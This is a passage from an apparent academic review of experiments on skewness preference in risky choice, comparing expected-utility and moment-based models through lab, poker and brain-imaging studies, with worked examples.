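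In a linear regression on these two measures, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if the measures were uncorrelated, where r is their correlation. Here that factor is about 60, so the experimenter needs about 60 times as many observations for the same precision. Overestimating the reward for skewness can also offset underestimating the penalty for standard deviation, leaving the fit almost unchanged. Including the mean, which also rises with the chance of winning, makes the weights even harder to estimate.

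Ebert suggests using the formulas for two-outcome lotteries to calibrate experiments. For example, an experimenter can hold the mean constant and combine standard deviations of £2 and £4 with skewness values of −1.5, 0 and 1.5. This gives six lotteries in which standard deviation and skewness are uncorrelated. But like all two-outcome lotteries, they cannot test moment rules in general.

A different problem is that expected utility can fit almost any choices that respect dominance if the analyst lets u take any value at each payoff and every lottery uses new payoffs. Reusing the same amounts in many lotteries limits this freedom. But with four amounts or fewer, some three-moment rule can reproduce any ranking, as the previous section showed. A set of lotteries that tests both theories therefore needs at least five amounts, each appearing in several lotteries. The equal-moment pair uses five: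 losses of £2 and £1, no change, and gains of £1 and £2.

Restricting u to a familiar family of functions makes expected utility easier to test, but a poor fit may then be due to the choice of family rather than to expected utility itself. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, note that common parametric methods link the different orders of risk preference in ways that do not match the data. Their method measures the strength of these preferences without assuming a formula for u, and allows for errors in people's decisions.

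Before collecting data, an experimenter can calculate each candidate rule's choice probabilities and keep the lottery pairs on which those probabilities differ most. Simulating choices from each rule then shows whether the planned analysis would identify the rule that generated them. The simulation should include people who follow neither theory, since probability weighting can produce both the preference for X and the common-ratio reversal.

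## Experiments on whether people seek skewness

Several research groups have offered people lotteries with the same mean and variance but different skewness. In most of these experiments, more people preferred the more skewed lottery, but a substantial minority did not, and in one experiment more people preferred the less skewed one.

### Skewness seeking without prudence

Ebert and Wiesen (2009), in *An experimental methodology testing for prudence and third-order preferences*, gave 72 students in Bonn two sets of questions, with payoffs in an experimental currency called Taler (€0.15 each). Eight questions offered two-outcome lotteries. In one, students had 160 Taler and chose between these options:

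- a 25% chance of losing 80 Taler, and otherwise no change;
- a 25% chance of winning 40 Taler, and otherwise a loss of 40 Taler.

Both lotteries have a mean of −20 and a variance of 1,200, but S is −1.15 for the first and +1.15 for the second. Across the eight questions, participants chose the positively skewed lottery 77% of the time.

This result does not distinguish between the theories. Any rule with a positive weight on skewness favours the second option, but a person with logarithmic utility of the final amount also prefers it, valuing it 1.8 Taler more than the first. A person who values money linearly and has Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function values it about 18 Taler more.

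The other 16 questions tested prudence using Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger's method, in which a person chooses whether to add a zero-mean risk to the better or the worse of two equally likely outcomes. Ebert and Wiesen used asymmetric risks, so the options also differed in their fourth moments. In these questions, 65% of choices were prudent. Ebert and Wiesen classified students as prudent if they made at least 12 prudent choices out of 16, and as skewness seeking if they made at least 7 skewness-seeking choices out of 8. By these criteria, 34 students were prudent and 43 were skewness seeking. Only 23 were both, so almost half of the skewness seekers did not qualify as prudent.

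Three-moment rules do not predict this difference. Ebert and Wiesen matched each two-outcome pair to two prudence pairs with the same mean, variance and difference in S. If a rule gives S or the third central moment a fixed weight, the difference in value is the same in all three pairs, so the logit rule predicts the same proportion of skewed choices in each. The gap between 77% and 65% is evidence against such rules, although students may have made more mistakes in the prudence questions, which were more complicated.

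Comparing two prudence questions avoids that problem. In both, students had 160 Taler and an even chance of winning another 40, and the prudent choice was to face an extra risk if they won the 40 rather than if they didn't. 50% of students chose prudently when the risk was a 90% chance of winning 13.3 Taler and a 10% chance of losing 120, and 75% did when it was a 10% chance of winning 120 and a 90% chance of losing 13.3. The mean, the variance and the difference in S are the same in both questions, so a rule with a fixed weight on skewness again predicts equal proportions. Logarithmic utility and probability weighting don't explain the result either. Under logarithmic utility, the prudent option is better by 2.9 Taler in the first question and by only 0.6 in the second, although fewer students chose it in the first. Under probability weighting, its advantage is almost the same in both.

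The moments still had some predictive value. For 7 of the 16 prudence questions, the two-outcome question with matching moments predicted students' answers better than any of the other seven two-outcome questions did. Chance alone would produce about two such cases.

### How common skewness seeking is

Bruenner, Levinský and Qiu (2009), in *Skewness preferences and asset selection*, offered 99 students in Jena 20 pairs of lotteries. One lottery in each pair dominated the other in the third order, and in 18 pairs the means and variances were equal. In one pair, the first lottery paid 10 with probability 0.1 and 110 otherwise, and the second paid 40 with probability 0.2 and 115 otherwise. Both have a mean of 100 and a variance of 900, but S is −2.67 for the first and −1.5 for the second.

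About 39% of the students chose the more skewed lottery at least 15 times out of 20, and 10% chose it fewer than six times. If everyone had chosen at random, only about 4% would have fallen into one of these two groups. Each theory can accommodate both groups, because a moment rule can put positive or negative weight on skewness, and an expected-utility maximiser's utility function can have a positive or negative third derivative.

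The students' preferences also changed over the rounds, even though they saw no results until the end. Only around 40% chose the more skewed lottery in the first two rounds, but more than two thirds did in most rounds after the sixth. No single fixed rule of either kind predicts such a change.

Other results count against the linear standardised form in particular. When two lotteries have the same mean and standard deviation, this form makes the difference in their values equal to b times the difference in S. How often people choose the more skewed lottery should therefore depend on the difference in S and not on the variance. Bruenner and colleagues found no significant effect of the difference in S, and the published version of their study, *Preferences for skewness* (Bruenner, Levínský and Qiu, 2010), reports that a higher variance made people more likely to choose the more skewed lottery.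 The variance form, the cube-root form and probability weighting all predict this effect of variance, as do common utility functions when the stakes are small.

In *Skewness Seeking*, Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto tested 148 Canadian students and, because students are an unusual group, also 131 executives on courses at a French business school. Each person made sets of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. From one choice to the next, the mean of the riskier lottery rose faster than that of the safer one, so the point at which a person switched to the riskier lottery measured their willingness to take risks. In three versions of the task, the riskier lotteries had an S of 0, 1.69 and 2.67, but their means and variances stayed the same. Every lottery had ten equally likely prizes, and the highest possible S for such a lottery is 2.67, which occurs when nine prizes are equal and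 the tenth is larger.

Both groups took more risks when the riskier lottery was positively skewed. Risk-averse, prudent expected-utility maximisers can respond in the same way, because a given variance lowers their expected utility less when the skew is positive. But Åstebro and colleagues estimated utility and weighting functions from the choices, and attributed the effect to two kinds of probability weighting. Optimism overweights good outcomes at any odds, and likelihood insensitivity overweights unlikely outcomes, good or bad.

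Their example is a choice between a certain 22 and equal chances of 50, 10 and 0, which have a mean of 20. A person who values money at face value and weights probabilities correctly takes the 22. The lottery is worth 24.6 to someone with moderate optimism, 22.4 to someone with likelihood insensitivity, and 27.4 to someone with both. The estimates showed optimism and likelihood insensitivity in both groups and no sign of convex utility, which would have been another reason to take the riskier lottery. Students were less optimistic than executives and more insensitive to likelihood. The difference in optimism disappeared after the researchers controlled for age.

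### Two experiments with opposite results

Bougherara, Friesen and Nauges (2020), in *Risk Taking with Left- and Right-Skewed Lotteries*, found that their subjects mostly avoided skewness. Their 210 subjects in Montpellier, mostly students, valued eight lotteries by choosing between each lottery and a list of sure amounts. All eight had a mean of €2.50 and the same kurtosis. The four with the larger standard deviation (€5.55) were these:

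| Lottery | S | Payoff with 50% chance | Payoff with 40% chance | Payoff with 10% chance | Average certainty equivalent | Middle of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | −0.397 | €6.83 | −€4.28 | €7.98 | €3.28 | €1.85 |
| C | −0.105 | €7.96 | −€2.26 | −€5.74 | €2.39 | €1.11 |
| A | +0.105 | −€2.96 | €7.26 | €10.74 | €4.03 | €3.89 |
| B | +0.397 | −€1.83 | €9.28 | −€2.98 | €2.95 | €3.15 |

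Subjects valued D above C and A above B, so among lotteries skewed in the same direction they preferred the one with lower S. But they also valued A above C, which is a preference for higher S. Subjects showed the same three preferences among the four lotteries with a smaller standard deviation.

No rule with a fixed weight on skewness fits this pattern. When the mean and standard deviation are constant, the certainty equivalent under such a rule is a straight-line function of S, so it must either rise or fall all the way down the table. The same is true of the average across people with different weights, because an average of straight lines is also a straight line. Logarithmic utility also fits poorly. If it applies to the payoff plus the €6 that subjects received to cover losses, B is worth about €0.29 more than A, but subjects on average valued B €1.08 less.

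Bougherara and colleagues point to the 10% outcome. It is the best payoff in A and D and the worst in B and C, so people who give it too much weight will overvalue A and D. Probability weighting has this effect, but the usual version is too weak. With Tversky and Kahneman's function and money at face value, A is worth only 4 cents more than B, and D only 16 cents more than C.

Bougherara, Friesen and Nauges (2022), in *Risk-taking and skewness-seeking behavior in a demographically diverse population*, obtained the opposite result from French adults of varied ages, education and occupations. The most common behaviour was to avoid risk and seek skewness. The experiment took the form of a web survey with six lotteries, each with a mean of €75 and an S of −0.8, 0 or 0.8. Three of them had a standard deviation of €20:

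| S | Payoff with 50% chance | Payoffs with 25% chance each | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | €92 | €42 and €75 | €67 |
| 0 | €75 | €46 and €104 | €75 |
| +0.8 | €58 | €75 and €108 | €83 |

The two experiments differed in both their lotteries and their participants. The laboratory lotteries had small payoffs, possible losses and little skewness, while the survey's had larger payoffs, only gains and stronger skewness. Within the survey, less educated participants sought skewness more. That fits a difference between students and the general population, but being a student cannot be the whole explanation, because students in Bonn, Jena and Canada mostly sought skewness.

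The shapes of the lotteries are a more likely reason. In the survey, both the best and the worst payoff rise with S. In the laboratory, moving from A to B or from D to C raises S but lowers both the best and the worst payoff, while moving from C to A raises all three. Someone who pays special attention to the extreme payoffs would therefore seek skewness in the survey and show the subjects' mixed pattern in the laboratory.

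The method of measurement could produce the same results. Both experiments used lists of sure amounts that ran from a lottery's lowest payoff to its highest. A person who tends to switch options near the middle of any list will value A above B, D above C and A above C, and will value the positively skewed lotteries most in the survey. Neither explanation accounts for every result. Of the two laboratory lotteries with an S of ±0.397 and the smaller standard deviation, subjects valued the negatively skewed one more (€2.82 against €2.42), although its best and worst payoffs were both lower. Switching near the middle would produce the opposite ranking, but the explanation based on the 10% outcome does account for this case.

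### Relative skewness and salience

The experiments described so far concern the skewness of each lottery by itself. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster also studied relative skewness. They call lottery X skewed relative to lottery Y if the difference in payoffs, X − Y, is positively skewed. Relative skewness therefore depends on how the payoffs are correlated.

The definition comes from salience theory, which Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed in 2012. The theory assumes that people give extra weight to events in which the two options' payoffs differ greatly, and that a given difference attracts more attention when both payoffs are small. If event i has probability πᵢ and the payoffs in it are xᵢ and yᵢ, the value of X is

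V(X) = Σ πᵢ h(xᵢ, yᵢ) xᵢ / Σ πᵢ h(xᵢ, yᵢ),

where h measures how much the event stands out. A simple choice for h is the difference between the payoffs divided by their sum.

The lotteries used earlier to illustrate correlation show the effect. Y pays £10 with probability 0.2 and £35 otherwise, and X pays £50 with probability 0.2 and £25 otherwise.

- If X pays £50 exactly when Y pays £10, then X − Y is +£40 with probability 0.2 and −£10 otherwise, with an S of 1.5. The first event is four times less likely than the second but has four times the h, so the two get equal weight. X is then worth £37.50 and Y £22.50.
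- If X pays £50 only when Y pays £35, and Y pays £10 only when X pays £25, then X − Y is +£15 with probability 0.4 and −£10 otherwise, with an S of only 0.41. X is now worth about £29.00 and Y about £25.30.

The advantage of X falls from £15 to less than £4, although neither lottery has changed. In one of their two laboratory experiments, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster varied the correlation while controlling for variance, and found that subjects' choices followed relative skewness as the theory predicts. This is evidence against every rule that values each lottery separately, including expected utility and three-moment rules. Such a rule could still explain a shift towards an even split if some correlations make the lotteries harder to compare and so add noise to choices, but this noise could not turn a minority into a majority.

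In their other experiment, subjects chose between a two-outcome lottery and a sure payment equal to its mean. They chose the lottery more often when it was more skewed, and skewness had a stronger effect when the mean was higher. Salience theory predicts this stronger effect if a given difference between payoffs attracts extra attention when the payoffs are small, and this extra attention fades as they grow. The worse outcome of a lottery then stands out at low payoffs partly because it is small, while at high payoffs attention depends mostly on how far an outcome is from the sure amount, so a large and unlikely prize gets more of it. A three-moment rule with fixed weights does not predict the stronger effect, because raising the mean adds the same amount to the values of both options.

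### Insurance in online poker

In the poker study by Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues, 83,219 people risked their own money and could exchange their chance of winning the pot for 99% of its expected payout. Players took this insurance in 20.0% of cases when their lottery was negatively skewed (a better than even chance of winning) and in 14.2% when it was positively skewed. In an earlier version of the paper, the gap grew from 1.5 percentage points near even odds to 8.7 points when one player had at least a 90% chance of winning.

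Some of the gap may reflect loss aversion. A player who is behind usually has to accept less than they put into the pot, so insurance locks in a loss. But money left in the pot by players who dropped out sometimes makes insurance a gain even for the player who is behind, and Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues used this to separate loss aversion from the effect of skewness. Among players with a 30% to 50% chance of winning, 18.2% insured when it meant a gain and 13.3% when it meant a loss. Controlling for whether insurance meant a gain or a loss cut the estimated effect of skewness from 2.3 to 0.9 percentage points per standard deviation.

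Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues conclude that the players' preference for skewness is inconsistent with expected utility. They accept that prudence can explain why someone prefers a lottery with positive S to one with the opposite S and the same mean and variance. Their objection concerns choices between a lottery and a sure amount, which they consider more relevant in practice. In the 2024 version of their argument, they no longer assume that u is strictly concave. They assume only that, for any mean and variance, there is a level of skewness above which a person takes the lottery. For lotteries that pay a prize or nothing, they also assume that this threshold is the same for every size of prize.

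No utility function allows this. Set u(0) = 0, ignore the 1% fee, and suppose the person takes the sure amount whenever the chance of winning is above 50% and the lottery whenever it is below. At an 80% chance, u(0.8x) ≥ 0.8u(x) for every pot x. Applying this to a pot of 0.8x gives u(0.64x) ≥ 0.8u(0.8x) ≥ 0.64u(x). Two more steps give u(0.4096x) ≥ 0.4096u(x), so the person should also take the sure amount at a 41% chance, which contradicts the threshold. The contradiction remains with the fee if u is increasing.

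Each step in the chain uses a smaller pot, so the argument works only if the threshold is the same at all stakes. With a single pot, there is no contradiction. Suppose a player who receives a share z of the pot has utility u(z) = 3z² − 2z³, which rises from 0 to 1. At a 20% chance of winning, insurance pays 0.198 of the pot and has a utility of 0.10, while the lottery has an expected utility of 0.20, so the player keeps the lottery. At an 80% chance, insurance has a utility of 0.89 and the lottery 0.80, so the player insures. The third derivative of u is −12, so between two lotteries with the same mean and variance, the player prefers the less skewed one. The choices look like skewness seeking because the player is risk seeking at low means and risk averse at high ones.

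The case against expected utility therefore depends on how the same people behave across different pots. The gap persisted in pots of more than $100 (13.7% against 9.7%), and the estimated effect of skewness barely changed when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between players. Both results make it less plausible that a special utility function for one size of pot explains the choices. However, most players kept even their negatively skewed lotteries, so few choices fit the proof's definition of skewness preference.

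The evidence against the usual utility functions is stronger. A player with logarithmic utility and $1,000 who is competing for a $100 pot values a 20% chance of winning at $19.24 and an 80% chance at $79.23. Insurance pays $19.80 and $79.20 respectively, so this player would insure when behind but not when ahead, the reverse of the observed tendency. The fee partly explains this prediction, because it is 1% of the expected payout and so costs $0.80 when ahead but $0.20 when behind.

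Even if these choices conclusively ruled out expected utility, they would not favour a moment rule, because probability weighting also predicts them. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function and utility linear in money, the 20% chance is worth $26.08 and the 80% chance $60.74, so the player keeps the first and insures the second. Prudent expected utility also predicts sensitivity to skewness when the lotteries have equal means and variances, so that sensitivity alone cannot favour a moment rule.

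## Experiments that fit both kinds of model to the same choices

Sensitivity to skewness cannot by itself favour a moment rule over expected utility, so some researchers fit one formula from each theory to the same choices and compare the fits. Moment formulas have often fit better, but mostly in comparisons with a narrow version of expected utility.

### Small gambles against sure amounts

Symmonds and colleagues asked 24 people to choose between sure amounts and gambles drawn as pie charts. The 60 gambles combined ten levels of variance with six levels of S, so that neither measure predicted the other. Each gamble appeared three times, against a sure 90p, £1.20 or £1.50, so each person made 180 choices. The researchers paid out one choice in ten and excluded one person who always took the sure amount.

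For each of the other 23, they estimated the weights in each formula and the amount of noise in the person's choices. They compared the formulas mainly by the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where L is the probability that the fitted formula gives to all the person's choices together, and k is the number of quantities estimated. A lower AIC is better. The 2k is a penalty for flexibility, so an extra weight must raise ln L by more than 1 to improve the score. These are the totals for the 23 people:

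| Formula | Quantities estimated per person | Summed AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 1 | 4,139 |
| Mean and S | 2 | 3,993 |
| Power utility | 2 | 3,760 |
| Power utility with probability weighting | 3 | 3,674 |
| Mean and variance | 2 | 3,599 |
| Mean, variance and S | 3 | 3,431 |

The three-moment rule beat power utility by 329 points, though the difference per choice is small. The totals imply that the three-moment rule assigned a probability of about 66%, as a geometric average, to the option a person took, compared with 63% for power utility and 60% for the mean alone. The evidence is strong because these small differences add up over almost 4,000 choices.

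Almost half of the gap is unrelated to skewness, since the mean-variance rule leads power utility by 161 points with the same number of adjustable parameters.

The rest reflects a limitation of power functions, which describe attitudes to both variance and skewness with a single number. With money in pounds, the average weight on variance was −0.20, roughly what square-root utility implies at payoffs near £1.30. In the middle of the experiment's variance range, square-root utility adds about 2p to a lottery's value for each unit of S. But the average fitted weight on S was −0.09, a penalty of 9p per unit, and 15 of the 23 people disliked positive skewness.

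Symmonds and colleagues note that disliking both variance and positive skewness corresponds to a utility function that is S-shaped near the payoffs in question. They came close to testing such a function when they fitted cumulative prospect theory with a reference point of £1.20. If probabilities are unweighted, that model is expected utility with a utility function that can be S-shaped around £1.20. The prospect theory model also fitted worse than the three-moment rule, but this is evidence only against S-shaped functions that bend at exactly £1.20.

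When the researchers fitted the two halves of the session separately, 20 of the 23 people either liked skewness in both halves or disliked it in both. But the average strength of the preference changed between the halves, which no rule with fixed weights allows.

### What the fitted weights imply

The average weights give the rule

V = μ − 0.20σ² − 0.09S.

A free 27.6% chance of 30p has a mean of 8.3p, a variance of 0.018 and an S of 1.00, so its value under the rule is 0.083 − 0.004 − 0.090, or about −1.1p. Someone who followed the rule without noise would turn it down, and someone with the average amount of noise would do so 52% of the time. Under the same rule, a 72.4% chance of 30p, which has an S of −1.00, is worth 30.4p, slightly more than 30p for certain.

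These stakes are well outside the range of the experiment, where every gamble had a mean of about £1.30 and a variance of at least 0.1. So the examples show that the formula cannot be a general account of how people value lotteries, but they do not show that it described the choices in the experiment badly. They are another case of the scale problem of S.

The same weights can also violate dominance within the experiment's range. Suppose a gamble pays 65p, £1.15, £1.45 or £1.95 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and a second gamble is identical except that its top payoff is £2.15.

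| | Top payoff £1.95 | Top payoff £2.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.300 | 1.320 |
| Variance | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| Standardised skewness | 0 | 0.54 |
| V | 1.280 | 1.245 |

The better gamble loses 3.5p of value because its top payoff is now further from the rest. This fault could not show up in the experiment's data, because participants always chose between a gamble and a sure amount, never between two gambles. The weights are also averages over people who differed greatly, so the fault may be milder or more serious with any one person's weights.

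### Adding losses

In *Dissociable Influences of Skewness and Valence on Economic Choice and Neural Activity*, Wright, Symmonds and colleagues (2013) gave 27 people a similar task. Each person made 200 choices between a sure amount and a four-outcome lottery with the same mean. In half the choices, the sure amount was a gain of £12. In the other half, the researchers multiplied every amount by −1, so the sure amount was a loss of £12.

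People took the gamble 61% of the time when it was negatively skewed and 29% of the time when it was positively skewed, with similar differences for gains and losses. The best formula weighted variance differently for gains and losses and included a term for the third central moment. It predicted 73% of choices and beat expected utility, prospect theory and cumulative prospect theory. A formula with only the mean and variance predicted 59%.

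The 73% is less impressive because a simpler rule, with no weights to estimate, would be right about 66% of the time by predicting that everyone accepts negatively skewed gambles and refuses positively skewed ones.

That crude rule also suggests an explanation that does not involve moments. A lottery whose mean equals the sure amount usually has a better than even chance of paying more than that amount if its skewness is negative, and a worse than even chance if its skewness is positive. Someone who picks whichever option is more likely to pay more would therefore avoid positive skewness. An expected-utility maximiser would do much the same if u rose steeply around the sure amount.

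This could help explain why both experiments found an aversion to positive skewness when students elsewhere mostly sought it. Symmonds and colleagues suggest two other reasons: some earlier studies used very unlikely outcomes, and many mixed gains with losses. Neither of the two experiments used probabilities below 10% or combined gains and losses in a single lottery.

### The brain-imaging argument

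Symmonds and colleagues believed that behaviour could never separate the theories, so they scanned people's brains during the task with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Activity rose with variance in the right posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the head. It rose with the degree of positive skewness in the ventral striatum and the anterior insula, and with the degree of negative skewness in the medial prefrontal cortex.

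The researchers argue that a person who values lotteries by their moments has to work out the variance and skewness first, so some brain activity should vary with each, whereas a person who averages utilities needs neither number. In the scans, activity changed with the variance in one place and with the skewness in others, and the researchers call this strong evidence that the brain uses summary statistics.

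The last step is weak because brain activity can vary with a lottery's skewness without being an input to its value. A small chance of a large prize may be exciting, and a wide range of payoffs may demand more attention, whichever rule the person follows. Expected utility also varies with variance and skewness when the mean is fixed, so activity that tracked expected utility would be correlated with both. The separate locations are harder to explain this way, but a person could react to several features of a lottery in different parts of the brain and still choose by averaging utilities.

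Evidence that people compute value from the moments would have to include some sign of the combined value. Symmonds and colleagues looked for brain activity that varied with the value their three-moment rule gave to each gamble, and found none, even with a lenient statistical threshold. Nor did activity in any single area track S from its most negative to its most positive values, as we might expect if S entered the calculation as one number. Wright and colleagues found no signal of overall value either. They caution that the signal may still exist, since the brain may spread it over many areas in a pattern that standard methods miss. This is reasonable, but the same explanation could account for a missing expected-utility signal.

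Some results do connect brain activity to preferences. In the anterior insula, the response to positive skewness was stronger in people who liked positive skewness more. In the parietal area, the difference in activity between accepting a gamble and taking the sure amount was larger in people who were more averse to variance. These correlations make it more likely that the areas play some part in decisions about risk, but they do not show what calculation the areas perform.

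Wu, Bossaerts and Knutson (2011), in *The Affective Impact of Financial Skewness on Neural Activity and Choice*, give another reason for caution. They scanned 19 people who watched the results of four gambles, all with a mean of zero:

- winning or losing $1 at even odds;
- winning or losing $2.75 at even odds;
- a 12.5% chance of winning $7, and otherwise losing $1;
- a 12.5% chance of losing $7, and otherwise winning $1.

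The last three have similar variances (7.6, 7 and 7). The anterior insula responded more to both skewed gambles than to the symmetric ones. Afterwards, people ranked the positively skewed gamble above the negatively skewed one, the opposite of the usual preference in the London experiments. Positive skewness therefore raised insula activity both in a group that liked it and in a group that mostly avoided it, so an observer could not tell from this activity alone which group a person belonged to.

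Timing could matter too, since brain activity that began only after a decision could not have helped produce it. Symmonds, Moran and colleagues (2013), in *The chronometry of risk processing in the human cortex*, used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and follows changes much faster than fMRI. In 15 people, activity in parietal and prefrontal areas varied with the variance and the third central moment within half a second of a gamble appearing. Almost every button press came at least a second after the gamble appeared, so the activity is probably not just a response to having chosen. It could still reflect a quick impression of how uneven the amounts on the screen are, which need not affect the choice.

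Even conclusive evidence that a person calculates with moments, perhaps from brain imaging, would not show that their choices depart from expected utility. Someone with a cubic utility function could work out a lottery's first three moments and combine them exactly as cubic utility requires. Their choices would then all maximise expected utility and satisfy the independence axiom.

### Described and sampled lotteries

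Spiliopoulos and Hertwig ran a much larger comparison in 2019, using 37,720 choices from six existing datasets. In three datasets, the experimenters stated each lottery's payoffs and probabilities. In the other three, people had to learn them by pressing two buttons, each of which drew a random payoff from one lottery. They could press the buttons as often as they liked before choosing. For these lotteries, the fitted formulas used the frequencies each person had seen, not the true probabilities.

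The contest had three candidates: power utility, cumulative prospect theory and a three-moment rule in the variance form. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig did not assume that everyone followed the same one. They used latent classes, which are groups whose members the researcher cannot identify in advance. If a share π₁ of people follow rule 1, a share π₂ follow rule 2 and so on, the probability of one person's whole series of choices is

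π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + π₃L₃,

where each L is the probability of the series under that rule. The analysis estimates the shares and the weights within each class together, and then works out how likely each person is to belong to each class.

A rule can have a class share of 100% even when other rules predict nearly as well, because a small advantage per choice adds up over many choices. Suppose two classes are equally common, and one rule gives a person's choices an average probability of 70% while the other gives them 65%. Over 60 choices, the first rule makes the person's choices (0.70/0.65)⁶⁰, or about 85, times as likely as the second does, so the person belongs to the first rule's class with a probability of almost 99%.

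They used cross-validation to choose among combinations of classes. They divided each dataset into three parts, fitted the model to two and measured how well it predicted the third, repeating this so each part served once as the test. This protects against overfitting, in which a flexible formula fits the noise in its data and then predicts new choices badly. When several combinations scored within 0.01 of the best, they kept the simplest. They interpret a difference of 0.01 as about one extra correct prediction per 100 choices.

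| Lotteries | People | Prospect theory | Three-moment rule | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described, two outcomes against a sure amount | 40 | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Described, up to three outcomes | 80 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Described, up to three outcomes | 158 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sampled, two outcomes against a sure amount | 80 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Sampled, three outcomes | 80 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
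| Sampled, three outcomes | 70 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The three-moment rule therefore did best with complex sampled lotteries, and prospect theory with complex described ones. One possible reason is that people who watch a stream of payoffs form an impression of the average, spread and extremes without working out probabilities. Another is that lotteries with higher means also tended to have higher third central moments in the two sampled datasets with three outcomes, while the opposite was true in the other datasets. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig argue that this pattern cannot be the whole explanation, because some people also followed the three-moment rule in datasets without it.

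### Why expected utility had no class of its own

The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence against expected utility than they appear. Prospect theory includes power utility as a special case, with unweighted probabilities and no loss aversion. The prospect theory class can therefore reproduce every prediction of an expected utility class, so adding that class could hardly improve the score by the required 0.01.

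Spiliopoulos and Hertwig accept that some people in the prospect theory class may behave almost like expected-utility maximisers, but they think there are few of them. In the described dataset with 80 people, the average curvature and elevation of the weighting function were 0.94 and 1.06, where values of 1 for both would mean no weighting. They add that earlier studies, which allowed less variation within classes, typically put about 20% of people in a separate expected-utility class.

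The version of expected utility was also narrow. It applied one power function to the gains and losses in each lottery, ignoring the person's existing wealth. The exponent was the same for both, so a function that was concave for gains was convex for losses. Someone who weights probabilities correctly but minds a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain still maximises the expected utility of gains and losses, with a utility function that has a kink at zero. The expected utility class in this contest excluded such people, although the prospect theory class could include them.

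Even this narrow version predicted fairly well in most of the datasets. When Spiliopoulos and Hertwig assumed that everyone followed it, its cross-validation score was 0.018 to 0.046 below the best model's in five of the six datasets, or roughly two to five fewer correct predictions in every 100. The gap was largest, at 0.114, for described choices between a lottery and a sure amount, which is where Allais's examples suggest expected utility will predict worst.

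Prospect theory was not consistently the best model either. The usual weighting pattern, in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, was common only in that dataset. About 79% of its prospect theory class had the usual curvature and elevation, compared with 34% and 25% in the other described datasets and 5% in the sampled one. If the weighting function changes this much from one set of lotteries to another, good predictions within a dataset do not show that people have a fixed way of weighting probabilities.

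The results for the three-moment rule concern the unstandardised third central moment, so they do not support the linear standardised form. The rule also has the same problem with large stakes as the variance form. For described choices between a lottery and a sure amount, the average weights in the three-moment class were about −0.030 on variance and +0.0037 on the third central moment, in the units of the experiment's payoffs. With those weights, a 10% chance of any prize above about 63 has a higher value than the prize for certain. As in the scanner experiment, the average may not describe any one person, but a formula that fits choices well at one scale can imply absurd choices at another.

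### Later contests

Other evidence conflicts on how much skewness matters when people learn about lotteries by sampling them. *Experiencing risk* (2021) found widespread prudence in described lotteries but no evidence of it in sampled ones. In sampled lotteries, the average payoff people had seen strongly influenced their choices, and skewness mattered less than in described lotteries.

This can be reconciled with the 2019 contest, because a three-moment rule can predict best even with small weights on variance and skewness, in which case it mostly compares the lotteries' means. In the two sampled datasets where the rule predicted best for 100% of people, many of the estimated weights were close to zero, and average behaviour was nearer to maximising expected value than in the other datasets. About 73% of people in one of these datasets liked positive skewness, against 31% in the other. The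 class shares show how many people each formula predicted best, but not how strongly people cared about skewness.

*Variance, skewness and multiple outcomes in described and experienced prospects* (2022) compared five models in four settings. The lotteries were either described to people or sampled by them, and were either simple (one or two outcomes) or complex (three or four). Cumulative prospect theory fit a majority of people (75%) only when the lotteries were simple and described. Models with a preference for skewness did best for complex lotteries, fitting 57% of people when the lotteries were described and 68% when they were sampled. The result for complex described lotteries conflicts with the 2019 finding that everyone belonged to the prospect theory class. Conclusions about which theory is better can therefore depend on the lotteries used and the models compared.

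The same study found statistically significant evidence that 90% of participants behaved as if they used different models in different settings. Yet assuming that each person used a single model in every setting barely reduced the accuracy of predictions. This happens when a formula with suitable weights makes nearly the same predictions as the other models. A large sample can then show which model fits better, even though another predicts almost as well.

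He, Analytis and Bhatia (2022), in *The Wisdom of Model Crowds*, compared a wider set of 58 models on 19 datasets containing 76,910 choices by 825 people. The models included expected utility, prospect theory and several that penalise the spread of payoffs. Others relied on regret, disappointment, attention or simple thresholds. The researchers fitted each model to each person separately and tested how well it predicted that person's choices.

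Averaging the predictions of many models worked better than using any one of them, and He and colleagues conclude that the models complement each other because they capture different parts of how people decide. That may be right, but averaging would help even if one model were true. Each model's weights contain errors because they come from a limited number of choices, and some of these errors cancel when the predictions are combined.

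Their datasets are large, but every lottery has at most two outcomes, so the choices can be used to compare particular formulas, but no number of them could refute moment rules as a class.

In *An Ontology of Decision Models*, He, Zhao and Bhatia used computer analysis to map how 89 models of risky choice and of choices between present and future rewards are related. Such a map can complement experiments by helping researchers avoid comparing models that have different names but make similar predictions.

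### Moments of utility

The experiments so far compare power utility with moment rules that have fixed weights. The two agree on all lotteries only when both reduce to the mean. A different approach, which goes back to Allais, takes moments of utilities.

The difference can be large. The two houses from the first section have the same variance in money, but under logarithmic utility, house A's possible utilities have a variance of 0.224 and house B's only 0.060, because the logarithm magnifies the gap between £30,000 and the other payoffs. Someone who dislikes dispersion in utility would have a reason to prefer house B even without a taste for skewness.

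*Modifying the Mean-Variance Approach to Avoid Violations of Stochastic Dominance* proposes the rule

V = U − ρr.

Here U is the lottery's expected utility, ρ is a number between −1 and 1, and r is the mean absolute semideviation of utility. Each outcome whose utility is below U adds its shortfall times its probability to r. A person with a positive ρ dislikes dispersion in utility. If ρ is zero, the rule is exactly expected utility.

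The limits on ρ prevent the violations of dominance that occur under ordinary moment rules. Suppose an outcome with probability p improves, so its utility rises by a small amount δ, and let q be the total probability of the outcomes below U. Expected utility rises by pδ, which widens every shortfall by the same amount.

- If the improved outcome is above U, r rises by qpδ, so V changes by pδ(1 − ρq).
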